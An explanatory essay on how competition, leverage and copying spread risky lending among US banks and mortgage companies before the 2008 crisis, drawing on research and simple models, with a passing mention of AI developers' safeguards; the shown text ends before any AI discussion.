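# Competition and risk-taking among banks and lenders before the 2008 crisis, with lessons for AI developers

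## How mortgage lending and bank leverage worked before 2008

The financial crisis of 2007 and 2008 began with losses on American home loans and ended with the failure or rescue of some of the world's largest financial firms. In the years before it, many lenders loosened their lending standards, the conditions a borrower must meet to get a loan, such as proof of income, a deposit and a limit on debt relative to income. Many also raised their leverage, the ratio of a firm's total assets to its equity (the capital that belongs to its owners). Some of the lenders that went furthest also grew fastest, and economists still disagree about how much competition led others to follow. A similar question now arises about companies competing to build artificial intelligence, whose safeguards also take time and money.

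The higher a firm's leverage, the smaller the loss it can survive. A bank with $100 of assets and $4 of capital has borrowed the other $96. Its leverage, the ratio of assets to capital, is 25, and a 4 percent fall in the value of its assets wipes out its capital. With $10 of capital, it would have $6 left after the same fall. Owners accept the danger because borrowing also magnifies their profit in a good year.

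Who lent the $96 also matters. Depositors with government insurance have little reason to withdraw their money in a panic. Wholesale funding, which a bank borrows from financial markets, can disappear within days because much of it falls due quickly and the lenders can decline to renew it.

### One mortgage, from broker to investor

Until the early 1970s, the bank or savings association that made an American mortgage usually kept it. The lender funded the loan with deposits, collected the payments, and bore the loss if the borrower stopped paying. *Securitization and the Mortgage Crisis* (2010), a staff report for the congressionally appointed Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, calls this the "originate-to-hold" model. Securitization replaced much of it. Firms pooled loans and sold investors claims on the payments, which let lenders make new loans without waiting for old ones to be repaid.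 By 1998 lenders were selling 64 percent of the mortgages they made.

*Understanding the Securitization of Subprime Mortgage Credit* (Ashcraft and Schuermann, 2008) follows one pool of mortgages from 2006, from the borrowers to the bondholders. The pool held 3,949 loans, worth $881 million, from New Century Financial, a California company that was then the second-largest subprime lender in the country. A subprime mortgage is a home loan to a borrower with a weak credit record, usually at a higher interest rate, but the industry never agreed on an exact definition. According to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *The Mortgage Crisis* (2010), some statistics count loans above a certain interest rate, some count every loan from a specialist lender, and some use the label on the bonds.

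The average loan in the New Century pool was about $223,000, and the average loan-to-value ratio (the mortgage as a share of the property's value) was 80 percent, so the price of the house could fall by a fifth before a sale would no longer cover the debt. Nearly nine-tenths of the money was in loans whose interest rate stayed fixed for only the first two or three years. On a plain loan with a two-year fixed rate, the payment would rise by 14 percent in the 25th month and another 12 percent in the 31st, even if market rates didn't change. Ashcraft and Schuermann suspected that lenders expected the borrower to refinance before then, which is possible only if a lender is willing to make a new loan.

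Mortgage lending often began with a broker, an independent agent who took the application and found a lender but did not lend any money. *Competition in mortgage markets*, a study by Rosen from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, cites an estimate that brokers helped arrange 68 percent of American home loans in 2004. The borrower paid the broker a fee, and the broker lost nothing directly if the borrower later defaulted. The lender often paid the broker a second fee, which gave brokers a reason to steer people towards more expensive loans. Richard Bitner, a former subprime lender, told the commission of the "significant financial gain" in selling loans at above-par interest rates, as HousingWire reported.

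A company like New Century borrowed most of the money it lent at closing. A bank or securities firm gave it a "warehouse line", a short-term loan secured on the mortgages it had not yet sold. In Ashcraft and Schuermann's example, the warehouse lender advances $9 million against $10 million of mortgages and the mortgage company provides the other $1 million, so its leverage is 10. If the warehouse lender becomes nervous and will advance only $8 million, the company has to find another $1 million at once.

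The mortgage company earned fees from the borrower and a profit on the sale of the loan. A pool of loans with a face value of $100 million might sell for $102 million because the buyer would collect the interest. On a $223,000 loan, that premium is about $4,500, which the company received soon after closing instead of over thirty years. Most of the risk passed to the buyer, but the company kept some because it made promises about the loans. There were 26 in this deal, including one that no loan in the pool was already in default. If a promise proved false, New Century generally had to buy the loan back, which it could do only as long as it had the capital.

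A subsidiary of Goldman Sachs bought the loans and sold them to a trust, a separate legal entity that kept them out of creditors' reach if either firm went bankrupt. The trust issued bonds to pay for the loans. An arranger like Goldman earned fees plus anything investors paid above the bonds' face value, and it could lose money on whatever it had not yet sold or chose to keep. It also paid the rating agencies, here Moody's and Standard & Poor's, to grade the bonds. Another company, Ocwen, collected the borrowers' payments for an annual fee of half a percent of the loan balance, initially about $4.4 million a year.

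The remaining losses fell on the investors in a fixed order. The trust had divided its bonds into layers, called tranches. Those with the top rating, AAA, made up 79 percent of the pool, earned the least interest and would lose money last. An unrated slice of 1.4 percent would lose money first. Borrowers paid 8.3 percent interest on average, while interest on the bonds and running costs took about 6.2 percent, and the difference could cover some defaults before even the unrated slice lost money.

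Based on how many borrowers had fallen behind by August 2007, Ashcraft and Schuermann projected losses of 8.6 percent of the pool over its life, or about twice that if borrowers could no longer refinance. Leaving aside the interest cushion, a loss of 8.6 percent would wipe out every tranche rated A-minus or lower and more than a quarter of the next one up. Twice that loss would reach the tranche just below AAA, but the AAA holders would still get their principal back.

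Banks sometimes kept part of the risk from the loans they pooled. *Subprime Lending*, a chapter of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's final report, describes a deal in which Citigroup bought loans from New Century, pooled them, and kept half of the lowest tranche. A hedge fund held the other half.

### Four kinds of firm and their capital rules

The firms in this chain worked under different regulators, and the amount of capital they had to hold differed a great deal.

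| Kind of firm | Main source of money | Part in the chain | Capital rule before the crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deposit-taking banks | Deposits, plus wholesale funding | Made loans through branches and brokers, kept some and sold the rest | At least 8 percent of assets after weighting for risk, with ordinary mortgages at half weight; also a minimum relative to total assets |
| Non-bank mortgage companies | Warehouse lines and loan sales | Made loans, largely through brokers, and sold most of them | No federal rule like the banks'; state licensing rules and the terms of warehouse lenders and loan buyers |
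| Securities firms | Wholesale funding, much of it very short-term | Financed mortgage companies, pooled loans and sold the bonds | Securities and Exchange Commission rule for their trading subsidiaries; from 2004 the largest could apply to use their own risk models |
| Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac | Bonds that investors assumed the government would stand behind | Bought loans that met their guidelines and guaranteed the resulting bonds | 2.5 percent of the assets they held, 0.45 percent of the mortgages they only guaranteed |

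Under the risk-weighted rule, a bank that kept a $100 mortgage needed about $4 of capital. If it sold the mortgage and bought $100 of AAA mortgage bonds instead, it needed $1.60, because the rule relied on credit ratings and gave AAA bonds a risk weight of one-fifth. Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac needed 45 cents of capital to guarantee the same mortgage.

Congress had created Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac to build a market in which lenders could sell their loans. The two companies took over the risk that borrowers would default, for a fee of 0.20 to 0.25 percent a year. They influenced lending standards because lenders had to follow their guidelines to sell to them. Lenders sold loans that fell outside those guidelines mainly through private deals like New Century's, although Fannie and Freddie bought top-rated tranches from such deals as investments.

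Many banks owned mortgage companies. According to the commission staff's figures, independent mortgage companies made about 30 percent of all American mortgages between 2004 and 2006 and about half of the higher-priced ones, which were largely subprime loans.

### From 2000 to 2008

Subprime lending had already been through a smaller boom. It ended in 1998, when a debt crisis in Russia scared investors away from risky bonds and several mortgage companies that relied on short-term funding went bankrupt. By 2001 the business was growing again. Lenders made $190 billion of subprime loans that year, about 9 percent of all US mortgage lending.

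Interest rates fell until the middle of 2003, and Americans took out more than 15 million refinancing loans that year, most of them outside the subprime market. Then the refinancing wave ended. Between 2003 and 2004, the volume of new loans that Fannie and Freddie could buy or that federal agencies insured fell from $2.7 trillion to $1.3 trillion, while subprime lending rose from $335 billion to $540 billion.

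Subprime lending peaked in 2005 at $625 billion, more than a fifth of the market. (Another table in Ashcraft and Schuermann, from the same trade publisher, gives $664 billion.) Loan terms had loosened, even though the average subprime borrower's credit score was somewhat higher by then than in 2000. Between 2000 and 2006, the average loan-to-value ratio in subprime pools rose from 79.5 to 85.5 percent, and the share of borrowers who fully documented their income fell from 73 to 58 percent. Loans with a second mortgage that the first lender did not know about rose from about 1 percent of the total to more than 27 percent.

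House prices began to fall in 2006, but subprime lending still totaled $600 billion that year. Defaults climbed in 2007, and the warehouse lenders that financed mortgage companies asked them for more collateral. The specialist lender New Century could not meet such a demand on 2 March 2007 and filed for bankruptcy a month later. Dozens of other specialist lenders failed in the first half of that year. In July the rating agencies downgraded bonds from almost half of the previous year's subprime deals, and in August the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, cut the rate at which it lends to banks. The securities firm Bear Stearns needed a rescue in March 2008. That September the government took control of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, Lehman Brothers went bankrupt, and the Federal Reserve bailed out the insurer AIG.

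### Selection among lenders

Selection among firms is a change in the mix of strategies that happens because some firms grow faster or are copied more than others. If a lender with loose standards doubles in size while a strict one stays the same size, the average loan becomes riskier even though both lenders follow the same rules as before.

Mortgage lenders differed in how much risk they took. Rosen compared home-purchase loans from 1995 to 2007 and found that banks made safer loans than non-bank mortgage companies did. The banks' loans were smaller relative to the borrower's income and the value of the house, and their borrowers had better credit scores. Banks with a branch in the borrower's county made the safest loans.

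Some strategies must then spread faster than others, either through growth, when the firms that use them win market share, or through copying, when rivals adopt them. In Rosen's figures, banks with a local branch made 34 percent of home-purchase loans at the start of 1995 and 24 percent by the middle of 2006, while the non-bank companies' share rose from 27 percent at the start of 2000 to 37 percent in early 2005. New Century's lending grew by 59 percent a year between 2000 and 2004. Copying is harder to see in market shares, since a strict bank that adopts a loose rival's terms may keep the same share.

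The third ingredient is that the difference persists. A lender that is loose one year and strict the next has little lasting effect on the market, however fast it grew in between. Some of the subprime lenders of the 1990s carried on under new names or owners. Long Beach was the predecessor of both Ameriquest and Long Beach Mortgage, which the commission counted among the more aggressive lenders of the next decade. But a loose lender cannot last forever, because the losses from its bad loans mount. By the end of 2007, the non-bank companies' share of home-purchase loans had fallen back to 22 percent. A loose lender's effect on the market therefore depends largely on how much it can grow, and how many others imitate it, before the losses arrive.

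The market shares are consistent with competition having favoured lenders with the loosest standards and the least capital, but they also fit other explanations. New Century owed much of its growth to an online system that gave quick preliminary approvals, which a strict lender could also have used. Belsky and Richardson (2010), in *Understanding the Boom and Bust in Nonprime Mortgage Lending*, put most weight on a worldwide glut of money in search of returns, which could have loosened standards at every lender at once. Competitive selection mattered a great deal only if lenders grew, or were imitated, because they were loose or highly leveraged, and those that held back lost business as a result.

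## Why risky lenders reported better results for years

Bank owners and investors commonly judge a bank by its return on equity, which is profit divided by the owners' capital. The figure depends on how well the bank's assets did and on how much the bank borrowed to buy them. Multiplying and dividing by total assets separates the two:

return on equity = profit / equity = (profit / assets) × (assets / equity) = return on assets × leverage

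Return on assets is the profit on each dollar of loans and other assets, after the bank has paid interest on its own borrowing. A bank can raise its return on equity by lending to weaker borrowers at higher rates, or by funding the same assets with less capital. Neither takes much skill, but in a good year the higher return is hard to distinguish from one earned through good management.

### Two invented banks

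If each year has a 10 percent chance of being bad, whatever happened the year before, a careful bank and a risky bank might compare as follows.

| | Careful bank | Risky bank |
|---|---|---|
| Leverage | 12 | 25 |
| Return on assets in a good year | 0.8% | 1.2% |
| Return on assets in a bad year | −1% | −6% |
| Return on equity in a good year | 9.6% | 30% |
| Return on equity in a bad year | −12% | −150%, so the bank fails |
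| Expected return on assets | 0.62% | 0.48% |

The risky bank's assets are the worse investment. Their expected return is 0.48 percent (0.9 × 1.2 − 0.1 × 6), against 0.62 percent for the careful bank's. But in a good year the risky bank reports about three times the careful bank's return on equity. Each year has a 90 percent chance of being good, so the chance of five good years in a row is 59 percent, and the chance of ten is 35 percent.

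The bank would survive a bad year with either the risky loans or the high leverage, but not with both. With the risky loans and a leverage of 12, it would earn 14.4 percent on equity in a good year and lose 72 percent of its capital in a bad one. With the careful bank's loans and a leverage of 25, it would earn 20 percent and lose 25 percent.

Tail risk is a small chance of a very large loss. It may not show up in several years of results, so five good years are only weak evidence against it. Suppose an investor at first thinks that high profits are equally likely to come from skill, with no hidden danger, or from the risky strategy in the table. Five good years are certain in the first case and have a 59 percent chance in the second, so by Bayes' rule the investor should raise the probability of skill from 50 percent to only 63 percent. Looking at other risky banks may not help either. If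 the bad year is a nationwide fall in house prices, it hits all of them together, so there is still a 59 percent chance that none has failed after five years.

The owners might prefer the risky bank even if they knew every number in the table. They cannot lose more than their capital, so their expected one-year return is 0.9 × 30 − 0.1 × 100, or 17 percent, compared with 7.4 percent at the careful bank. The bank's creditors, or the government if it has insured them, bear the rest of the loss. Owners who take each year's profit as dividends recover more than their original stake after four good years.

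Meiselman, Nagel and Purnanandam (2023), in *Judging Banks' Risk by the Profits They Report*, built a model with a good state and a bad state much like these. They assumed that banks buy their assets in a competitive market, where an asset that pays more in the good state must pay less in the bad one. The return on equity in the two states then obeys

R(bad) − R(safe) = −((1 − π) / π) × (R(good) − R(safe))

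where R(safe) is the riskless interest rate and π is the probability of the bad state, adjusted for investors' dislike of losing money in a crisis. If π is 10 percent, each extra percentage point earned in the good state implies nine points less in the bad one. Among 407 listed American banks, those with a high return on equity in 2006 did tend to have the worst stock returns on the worst days of the crisis that followed.

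The invented figures are close to real ones. In Meiselman and colleagues' sample, the median bank had a leverage ratio of about 13 before the crisis and earned a pre-tax return on equity of 20 percent. The most leveraged bank had a ratio of about 26. A bank can also earn more in both states without taking more risk, if it has little local competition or a better way of screening borrowers. Meiselman and colleagues left out the big credit-card lenders for this reason, and New Century's quick online approvals may have given it some similar advantage.

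### Why the losses came late

In the invented example, the bad year arrives by chance. In the mortgage market, rising house prices held the losses back for years.

Suppose a family buys a house for $250,000 with a loan of $212,500, or 85 percent of the price, and then loses the income it needs to make the payments. If the house has gained 10 percent in value, the family can sell it for $275,000, pay 6 percent in selling costs, repay the loan and keep $46,000. If the house has lost 10 percent, the same sale leaves the family $1,000 short of repaying the loan. The family's income is the same in both cases, but in the first the lender gets all its money back. Refinancing has a similar effect because the new loan pays off the old one, and the old lender records a full repayment.

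Demyanyk and Van Hemert (2007), in *Understanding the Subprime Mortgage Crisis*, tried to estimate how much weakness the boom had concealed. They used records on about half of all American subprime mortgages made between 2001 and 2007. For each loan, they estimated the chance that the borrower would fall behind on payments, given their credit score, the size of the loan relative to the house's value and the borrower's income, and several other features. They also adjusted for changes in local house prices and unemployment since the borrower took out the loan.

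After these adjustments, each year's loans performed worse than the previous year's from 2001 to 2007. This decline was hard to see in the unadjusted figures. Loans from 2001 had some of the highest delinquency rates, because interest rates were high, credit scores were low and house prices were rising slowly. Once Demyanyk and Van Hemert adjusted for these conditions, the 2001 loans performed best of the seven years. They also found the decline using only data up to the end of 2005, so a lender with similar records could have detected it before house prices began to fall. But their measure of loan quality is whatever their list of characteristics did not explain, and it may include invented incomes and hidden second mortgages as well as careless lending.

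*Ten Myths about Subprime Mortgages* (2009), published by the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, goes further and argues that falling house prices revealed the bad loans but did not cause the defaults. That seems too strong. In Demyanyk and Van Hemert's own estimates, weak house prices raised the odds of falling behind by 24 percent for loans made in 2006 and 39 percent for loans made in 2007, compared with the average. No other factor they examined contributed much to the poor performance of those two years' loans. The family in the example also defaults only if the price of its house has dropped.

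Accounting further delayed the reporting of losses. Banks recorded fees and sale profits almost at once, but losses came later, and American accounting rules at the time kept banks from recording most of them in advance. A bank could set money aside only for losses it had already incurred, meaning that past events had made the loss probable and the bank could estimate it. The rule was partly meant to stop banks from hiding profits in good years and releasing them in bad ones. But it also allowed a bank that made $100 million of loans and privately expected to lose $3 million on them over three years to report the fees and interest in the first year and leave out most of the $3 million. Losses also enter the accounts late and gradually during a crisis, so Meiselman and colleagues measured crisis damage by share prices.

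Growth alone can also lower a lender's reported default rate. Suppose that 4 percent of a lender's loans default in the year after it makes them. A lender that makes 100 loans a year will have 4 defaults among 200 loans at the end of the second year, a rate of 2 percent. A lender that makes 100 loans and then 200 will have 4 defaults among 300, or 1.3 percent. The loans are equally good, but the faster-growing lender reports the lower default rate as long as it keeps growing.

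### How extra credit first lowered delinquencies

Easier credit can reduce defaults across a whole area for a time. In *Credit-Induced Boom and Bust*, Di Maggio and Kermani (2016) studied the effects of a 2004 federal rule that exempted national banks from state laws against predatory lending. They compared counties where national banks had made a large share of the loans with counties where that share was small, and used states without such laws as a further comparison.

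In the states with these laws, the rule increased annual lending by 11 to 15 percent in the counties where national banks were most important, relative to those where they were least important. The extra lending reduced the share of loans at least 90 days late by about 0.4 percentage points between 2004 and 2006, or about 30 percent of the 1.25 percent average for those years. The effect reversed between 2008 and 2010, when the delinquency rate rose by about 1.5 points more in the counties where national banks were most important, again about 30 percent of the starting level.

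Di Maggio and Kermani think that borrowers who could get new credit used it to avoid default during the boom, and that the added debt left them more fragile afterwards. A 10 percent increase in loans also raised annual house-price growth by 3.3 percentage points and employment in businesses such as shops and restaurants by about 2 percent. Both effects would have helped people keep up their payments or sell without a loss.

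Meanwhile the loans were getting riskier, as the national banks lent 8 or 9 percent more to borrowers with high debts relative to income. A bank that judged its new standards by its default rate would have seen good reason to keep them, and perhaps to loosen them further.

The evidence linking the rule to the boom is stronger than the evidence linking it to the bust. Before 2004 the different groups of counties had been on similar paths, and Di Maggio and Kermani found no comparable effect in states that had no predatory-lending laws for the rule to override. They also showed that the counties with the biggest booms had the worst busts, but much else had changed by 2008, and they acknowledge that the bust is less clearly tied to the rule.

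### Fast-growing banks from 1973 to 2014

The mortgage boom was a single episode that ended with a shock to nearly every lender. Fahlenbrach, Prilmeier and Stulz (2016), in *Why Does Fast Loan Growth Predict Poor Performance for Banks?*, looked for the same pattern over four decades in 664 listed American banks, each with at least $2 billion of assets in 2013 dollars. Every year they sorted the banks into four equal groups by loan growth over the previous three years, then tracked the banks' shares and accounts for the next three. Because they compared banks within the same year, a recession that hurt all banks equally could not explain a difference between the groups.

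Shares in the quarter of banks with the fastest loan growth returned over 12 percentage points less over the following three years than shares in the quarter with the slowest, after adjusting for company size, valuation and recent share performance. Without that adjustment, the gap was more than 22 points. Fast growers were also about five percentage points more likely to have a return in the worst 5 percent of the sample. They did better than slow growers only in a few years around 2000. The gap in returns remained when Fahlenbrach and colleagues dropped every period that touched a recession. Growth in assets other than loans did not predict poor returns.

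The fast-growing banks looked better than the slow-growing ones in the year their growth was measured. Their return on assets was 0.21 percentage points higher, against a sample average of 0.77 percent. For a bank with assets of 12 times its equity, that adds two and a half points to return on equity. Three years later their return on assets was 0.16 points lower.

Loan-loss provisions, the amounts that banks deduct from profit to build up reserves against bad loans, moved the other way. As a share of loans, the fast growers' provisions began 0.38 percentage points below the slow growers' and ended 0.17 points above. The average was 0.68 percent. If loans make up about two-thirds of a bank's assets, the low provisions initially raised the fast growers' pre-tax profit, relative to the slow growers', by a quarter of a percentage point of assets. That could account for most of their early advantage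 in profit.

Fahlenbrach and colleagues had no data on individual loans, so they inferred from the banks' accounts that the fast growers were lending to riskier borrowers. If these banks had grown by offering cheaper loans to equally safe customers, their return on assets should have fallen at once, but it started high. The later losses came mainly from loans the fast growers had made themselves, rather than from bad loans they acquired by buying other banks.

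The sample covers loans that banks kept, and it leaves out independent mortgage companies and securities firms. It is good evidence that fast growth tends to go with hidden risk at ordinary banks, even without securitization. It is weaker evidence about lenders like New Century, which sold most of the loans they made.

### Whether managers knew

Managers may have known that their good results depended on tail risk, or they may have thought the loans were safe. Those who knew might have gone ahead because the owners' expected return was higher, as it is at the risky one of the two invented banks, where it is more than twice as high. Managers paid for this year's profit also have a personal incentive. The economist Raghuram Rajan suggested in 1994, in work that Fahlenbrach and colleagues discuss, that they may book fees now and accept worse loan quality later. Loan officers may also have known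 about the risk when their superiors didn't, if the bank rewarded growth and the executives could not observe every kind of risk.

Fahlenbrach and colleagues favour the explanation that banks misjudged the risk. They point first to the low provisions, because a bank that knew it was making riskier loans and reserved properly for them would have set aside more. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because accounting rules limited what a bank could reserve for losses it merely expected, and rapid growth temporarily lowers the ratio of bad loans to total loans. A manager who knew the risks might have reported much the same numbers.

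They also examined stock analysts' forecasts. The analysts expected the fast growers' long-term earnings to rise 1.9 percentage points a year faster than the slow growers'. Three years later, when the fast growers' profits had fallen behind, the analysts still expected those banks' earnings to grow 1.2 points a year faster. Investors evidently misjudged these banks. But analysts are outsiders, so their mistakes don't show what the managers believed.

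The length of the record is more persuasive. The pattern lasted for over forty years, even as banks changed how they paid their executives; stock options, for instance, became part of contracts only in the later years. Fahlenbrach and colleagues find it implausible that boards, auditors, investors and regulators all knew of the danger and failed to correct it for so long. Also, of the 596 banks in the main comparison, 256 were in the fastest-growing quarter at one time and the slowest-growing quarter at another. If lasting differences in incentives were the cause, one would expect the fast growers to keep growing fast. Managers who become too optimistic after some success could easily produce this switching, but so could a change of chief executive or bonus scheme.

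There is some direct evidence that the firms that pooled subprime loans knew some of them were getting riskier. Demyanyk and Van Hemert found that borrowers with high loan-to-value ratios became riskier over time, even compared with others who had similar credit scores and incomes. The interest rates on their loans also rose relative to rates on loans with lower ratios. The firms that pooled the loans effectively set those rates, so they had apparently noticed the added risk. Yet the average gap between subprime and prime mortgage rates narrowed over the same years, while loan quality fell. The narrowing doesn't prove that anyone misjudged the risk, because eager investors or competing lenders could have pushed subprime rates down.

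How banks used their profits is also weak evidence that their owners and managers knew about the risks. Meiselman and colleagues found that high payments to shareholders combined with high stock-based pay for managers predicted a bank's losses in a crisis about as well as return on equity did. Owners and managers who expected trouble would want to take their money out early, but those who were sure the profits would continue might want to do the same.

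Misjudgement probably explains more of the record at ordinary banks, while the firms that pooled subprime loans knew at least part of what they were doing. Many banks switched between fast and slow growth, so risky lending must have spread partly because existing banks changed their strategies, and some of them may have been imitating others. If the same reckless banks had always grown fastest, their rising market share alone might have been enough to change the average loan.

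## Models of how growth and copying spread a risky strategy

An industry can become riskier because its risky firms gain market share, or because its firms change their own conduct. A few lines of algebra separate the two effects. Let s be a firm's share of the industry and r its riskiness, for instance the average loan-to-value ratio of its mortgages. The industry's average riskiness, R, is the sum of s × r over all firms. If s′, r′ and R′ are the same quantities a year later, then

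R′ − R = Σ s′r′ − Σ sr

Adding and subtracting Σ s′r gives

R′ − R = Σ (s′ − s)r + Σ s′(r′ − r)

The first sum is the effect of shifting market shares, and the second is the effect of firms changing what they do.

Suppose a strict lender has 70 percent of the market and an average loan-to-value ratio of 80 percent, while a loose lender has the other 30 percent and a ratio of 90 percent. The market average is 83 percent. A year later, the loose lender's share has grown to 40 percent and the strict lender has raised its ratio to 82 percent, so the average is 85.2 percent. The shift in market share accounts for 1 point of the rise (0.1 × 90 − 0.1 × 80), and the strict lender's higher ratio accounts for the other 1.2 points (0.6 × 2).

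This is a version of an equation that George Price published in 1970 to describe evolution. It separates the two effects without identifying their causes. A strict lender that loosens its standards adds to the second sum whether it is copying a rival or responding to low interest rates.

### The two banks as an industry

The earlier example can be extended to an industry of many careful banks, which earn 9.6 percent on equity in a good year, and many risky banks, which earn 30 percent. The risky banks start with 10 percent of the industry's capital.

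Under the growth channel, no bank changes its strategy and every bank retains all its profit. Each good year multiplies the capital of the risky banks by 1.3 and that of the careful banks by 1.096. After seven good years, the ratio of risky to careful capital is

(0.10 / 0.90) × (1.3 / 1.096)⁷ = 0.367

so the risky banks have 0.367 / 1.367, or about 27 percent, of the industry's capital. They have an even larger share of its assets, about 43 percent, because of their higher leverage.

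When the risky strategy spreads by copying, the banks pay out their profits and stay the same size, but a fifth of the remaining careful banks switch to the risky strategy each year. After seven years, the careful share is 0.9 × 0.8⁷, or 19 percent, and the risky share is 81 percent.

| Good years so far | Risky share of capital, growth only | Copying only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
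| 1 | 12% | 28% | 29% |
| 3 | 16% | 54% | 61% |
| 5 | 21% | 71% | 80% |
| 7 | 27% | 81% | 90% |

When the risky strategy spreads through both growth and copying, the banks that were risky from the start hold only 17 percent of the capital after seven years. The formula therefore assigns about 7 points of the 80-point rise in the risky share to shifting market shares and the rest to changed conduct. But many of the banks that switched early grew quickly because they had switched. Applying the formula year by year would assign more of the rise to market shares, so a figure for either effect is hard to interpret without knowing the period it covers.

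The copying result depends heavily on how banks learn about each other. A fifth of careful banks can switch every year only if they all know about the risky banks' profits from the start, perhaps from a published ranking. If each careful bank instead encounters one other bank a year at random, and has a one-in-five chance of switching when that bank is risky, copying raises the risky share to only 29 percent after seven years, hardly more than growth does.

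The chance of seven good years in a row is 48 percent. Suppose they occur and the eighth year is bad. The risky banks lose all their capital and the careful banks lose 12 percent of theirs. The whole industry loses 36 percent if the risky strategy spread by growth, and 83 percent if it spread by copying. With the original mix of banks, the loss would have been 21 percent. The risky banks' creditors also lose an amount equal to half of those banks' capital. Only careful banks are left, so the average bank is much safer than at the start.

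### The replicator equation

The growth channel is an example of what evolutionary theorists call replicator dynamics. If x is the risky banks' share, and their capital grows at a rate g(risky) while the careful banks' grows at g(careful), then

dx/dt = x(1 − x) × (g(risky) − g(careful))

This follows from differentiating the risky banks' share of total capital, x. The share changes slowly when it is near zero, because there are few risky banks to grow, and when it is near one, because there are few careful banks left to displace. In the example, the two continuously compounded growth rates differ by about 17 percentage points a year, so the risky share rises by 1.5 points a year when it is at 10 percent and by 4.3 points a year when it is at 50 percent.

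Copying produces the same equation as growth if banks compare themselves with randomly chosen rivals and switch with a probability proportional to the gap in profits. A chart of a strategy's rise over time may therefore look the same whether it spread through growth or copying. Researchers have to follow individual firms to tell the two apart.

*Financial replicator dynamics* (Saha and Kavitha, 2020) models which strategy takes over when financial firms lend to each other. Safe agents put part of their money in a riskless bond and lend the rest to risky agents. The risky agents invest in an asset that usually pays well but occasionally suffers a shock, and if they cannot repay their loans, their lenders share the loss. One new agent joins each round, chooses a strategy after looking at the previous round's returns, and keeps it from then on.

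The newcomer meets two existing agents at random. If both use the same strategy, the newcomer adopts it. If their strategies differ, a well-informed newcomer compares the average returns of agents using each strategy over a large sample, while a poorly informed one copies whichever of the two agents did better.

When shocks are rare and the risky asset returns more on average than borrowing costs, almost all agents end up risky, however well informed the newcomers are. When the average return lies between the bond rate and the cost of borrowing, well-informed newcomers can produce a stable mix of risky and safe agents. In one of Saha and Kavitha's examples, the bond pays 17 percent and borrowing costs 19 percent. The risky asset gains 20 percent with 95 percent probability and loses 10 percent otherwise, for an average return of 18.5 percent.

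Let y be the share of safe agents. Leaving aside taxes and defaults, a safe agent keeps a fraction y of its money in the bond and lends the rest, so it earns 19 − 2y percent. A risky agent borrows y dollars for each dollar of its own and loses half a percent on the borrowed money, so it earns 18.5 − 0.5y percent. The two returns are equal when y is one-third. If the safe share is lower, each safe agent can lend more of its money at the higher rate, and newcomers join them. Saha and Kavitha's simulation settled at a safe share of 32 percent.

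Larger or more frequent shocks favour the safe strategy. With a loss of 15 percent instead of 10, the safe share rose to 60 percent. When shocks came in one round out of five and taxes were higher, the safe agents took over completely. But these results all require well-informed newcomers. In the same simulations, almost all poorly informed newcomers ended up choosing the risky strategy, because a risky agent does better than a safe one in any round when it escapes a shock.

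The model's main weakness when applied to lenders is its assumption that shocks hit each agent independently. Under that assumption, a large sample from a single round includes some agents that have just suffered a shock, so a newcomer can learn the true average return from it. But a nationwide fall in house prices hits most lenders at once, and before it happens even a well-informed newcomer would see the risky strategy earning more. A longer record of returns would help newcomers more than a larger sample of lenders.

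Viegas, Takayasu and colleagues (2013), in *Ecosystems perspective on financial networks*, simulated something closer to a national banking system, using historical US interest rates from 1973 to 2011. Each bank had a 1 percent chance per year of adopting the profit target and bonus rate of the most profitable bank, if these were higher than its own. Investors with poor returns also raised the returns they expected. Across about 900 runs, the timing of bank failures matched that of the real crises fairly well. When Viegas and colleagues switched off both kinds of adjustment, no crises occurred. In one run with crises in 1981 and 2008, banks with the most common strategy made up 30 percent of the failures in the first crisis and 90 percent in the second.

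The simulation shows that a little copying can have a large effect over several decades, but it is weak evidence about what caused the real crises. Banks in the model could copy only higher targets, so their targets were bound to rise. Viegas and colleagues also switched off the banks' copying and the investors' adjustments together, so it is hard to know whether copying alone would have had such a large effect.

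### Why the most successful firms tend to be risky

Firms looking for a strategy to copy are likely to start with those that earned the highest returns, where risk-takers are overrepresented even if their strategy is worse on average. Suppose returns are independent and normally distributed, with 90 careful banks averaging 10 percent with a standard deviation of 2 points, and 10 risky banks averaging 8 percent with a standard deviation of 8. Each risky bank has about a 16 percent chance of earning more than 16 percent in a given year, compared with 0.13 percent for each careful bank. A bank with a return that high therefore has a 93 percent chance of being risky. Risky banks also dominate the bottom of the ranking, so an observer who studied both ends would see that the strategy's results vary widely.

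The shape of the risk matters as well as its size. Dekel and Scotchmer (1999), in *On the Evolution of Attitudes towards Risk in Winner-Take-All Games*, modelled contests in which only the winner's strategy survives into the next generation. Their examples include two gambles that both pay 1 on average, the same as a safe option that always pays 1:

- One gamble pays 1.5 with a probability of two-thirds and otherwise nothing. It beats the safe option in two contests out of three, so it spreads when players compete in pairs.
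- The other pays 2.5 with a probability of one-third and otherwise 0.25. It usually loses to the safe option, so in pairs it dies out.

The second gamble does better in larger groups. A single player who uses it against nine safe players wins one contest in three, compared with one in ten if all the players had an equal chance. Dekel and Scotchmer proved that in large enough groups, the strategy with the best chance of an extremely high result generally takes over. Risky mortgage lending was more like the first gamble, because it usually earned a bit more than careful lending but occasionally lost a great deal. Such a strategy can spread among a handful of local rivals who compare themselves with each other, even without a national ranking.

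Early success can also increase the chance of later success. In a 2012 model by Jerker Denrell and Chengwei Liu, which *A normative theory of luck* compares with several others, the most successful tend to be those for whom this effect is strong. Early luck can then outweigh ability so much that exceptional results indicate lower ability. This can happen without anyone choosing a risky strategy. In a 1991 model by James March, by contrast, the winners of intense competition are mostly those who took excessive risks and were lucky. Both processes probably played some part in mortgage lending before 2008, because extra lending raised local house prices, which made existing loans look safer.

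All of this applies even when everyone can see every result. Hirshleifer and Plotkin (2021), in *Moonshots, investment booms, and selection bias in the transmission of cultural traits*, added the problem that people notice successes more than failures. In their model, firms decide one after another whether to adopt a project that is either good for all of them or bad for all of them. A good project succeeds with probability p > 1/2, and a bad one with probability 1 − p. Each firm looks at the visible results of earlier firms and does not allow for the ones it can't see.

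Let β be the chance that a success is visible divided by the chance that a failure is. When the project is bad, visible successes outnumber visible failures on average if β(1 − p) is greater than p, or

β > p / (1 − p)

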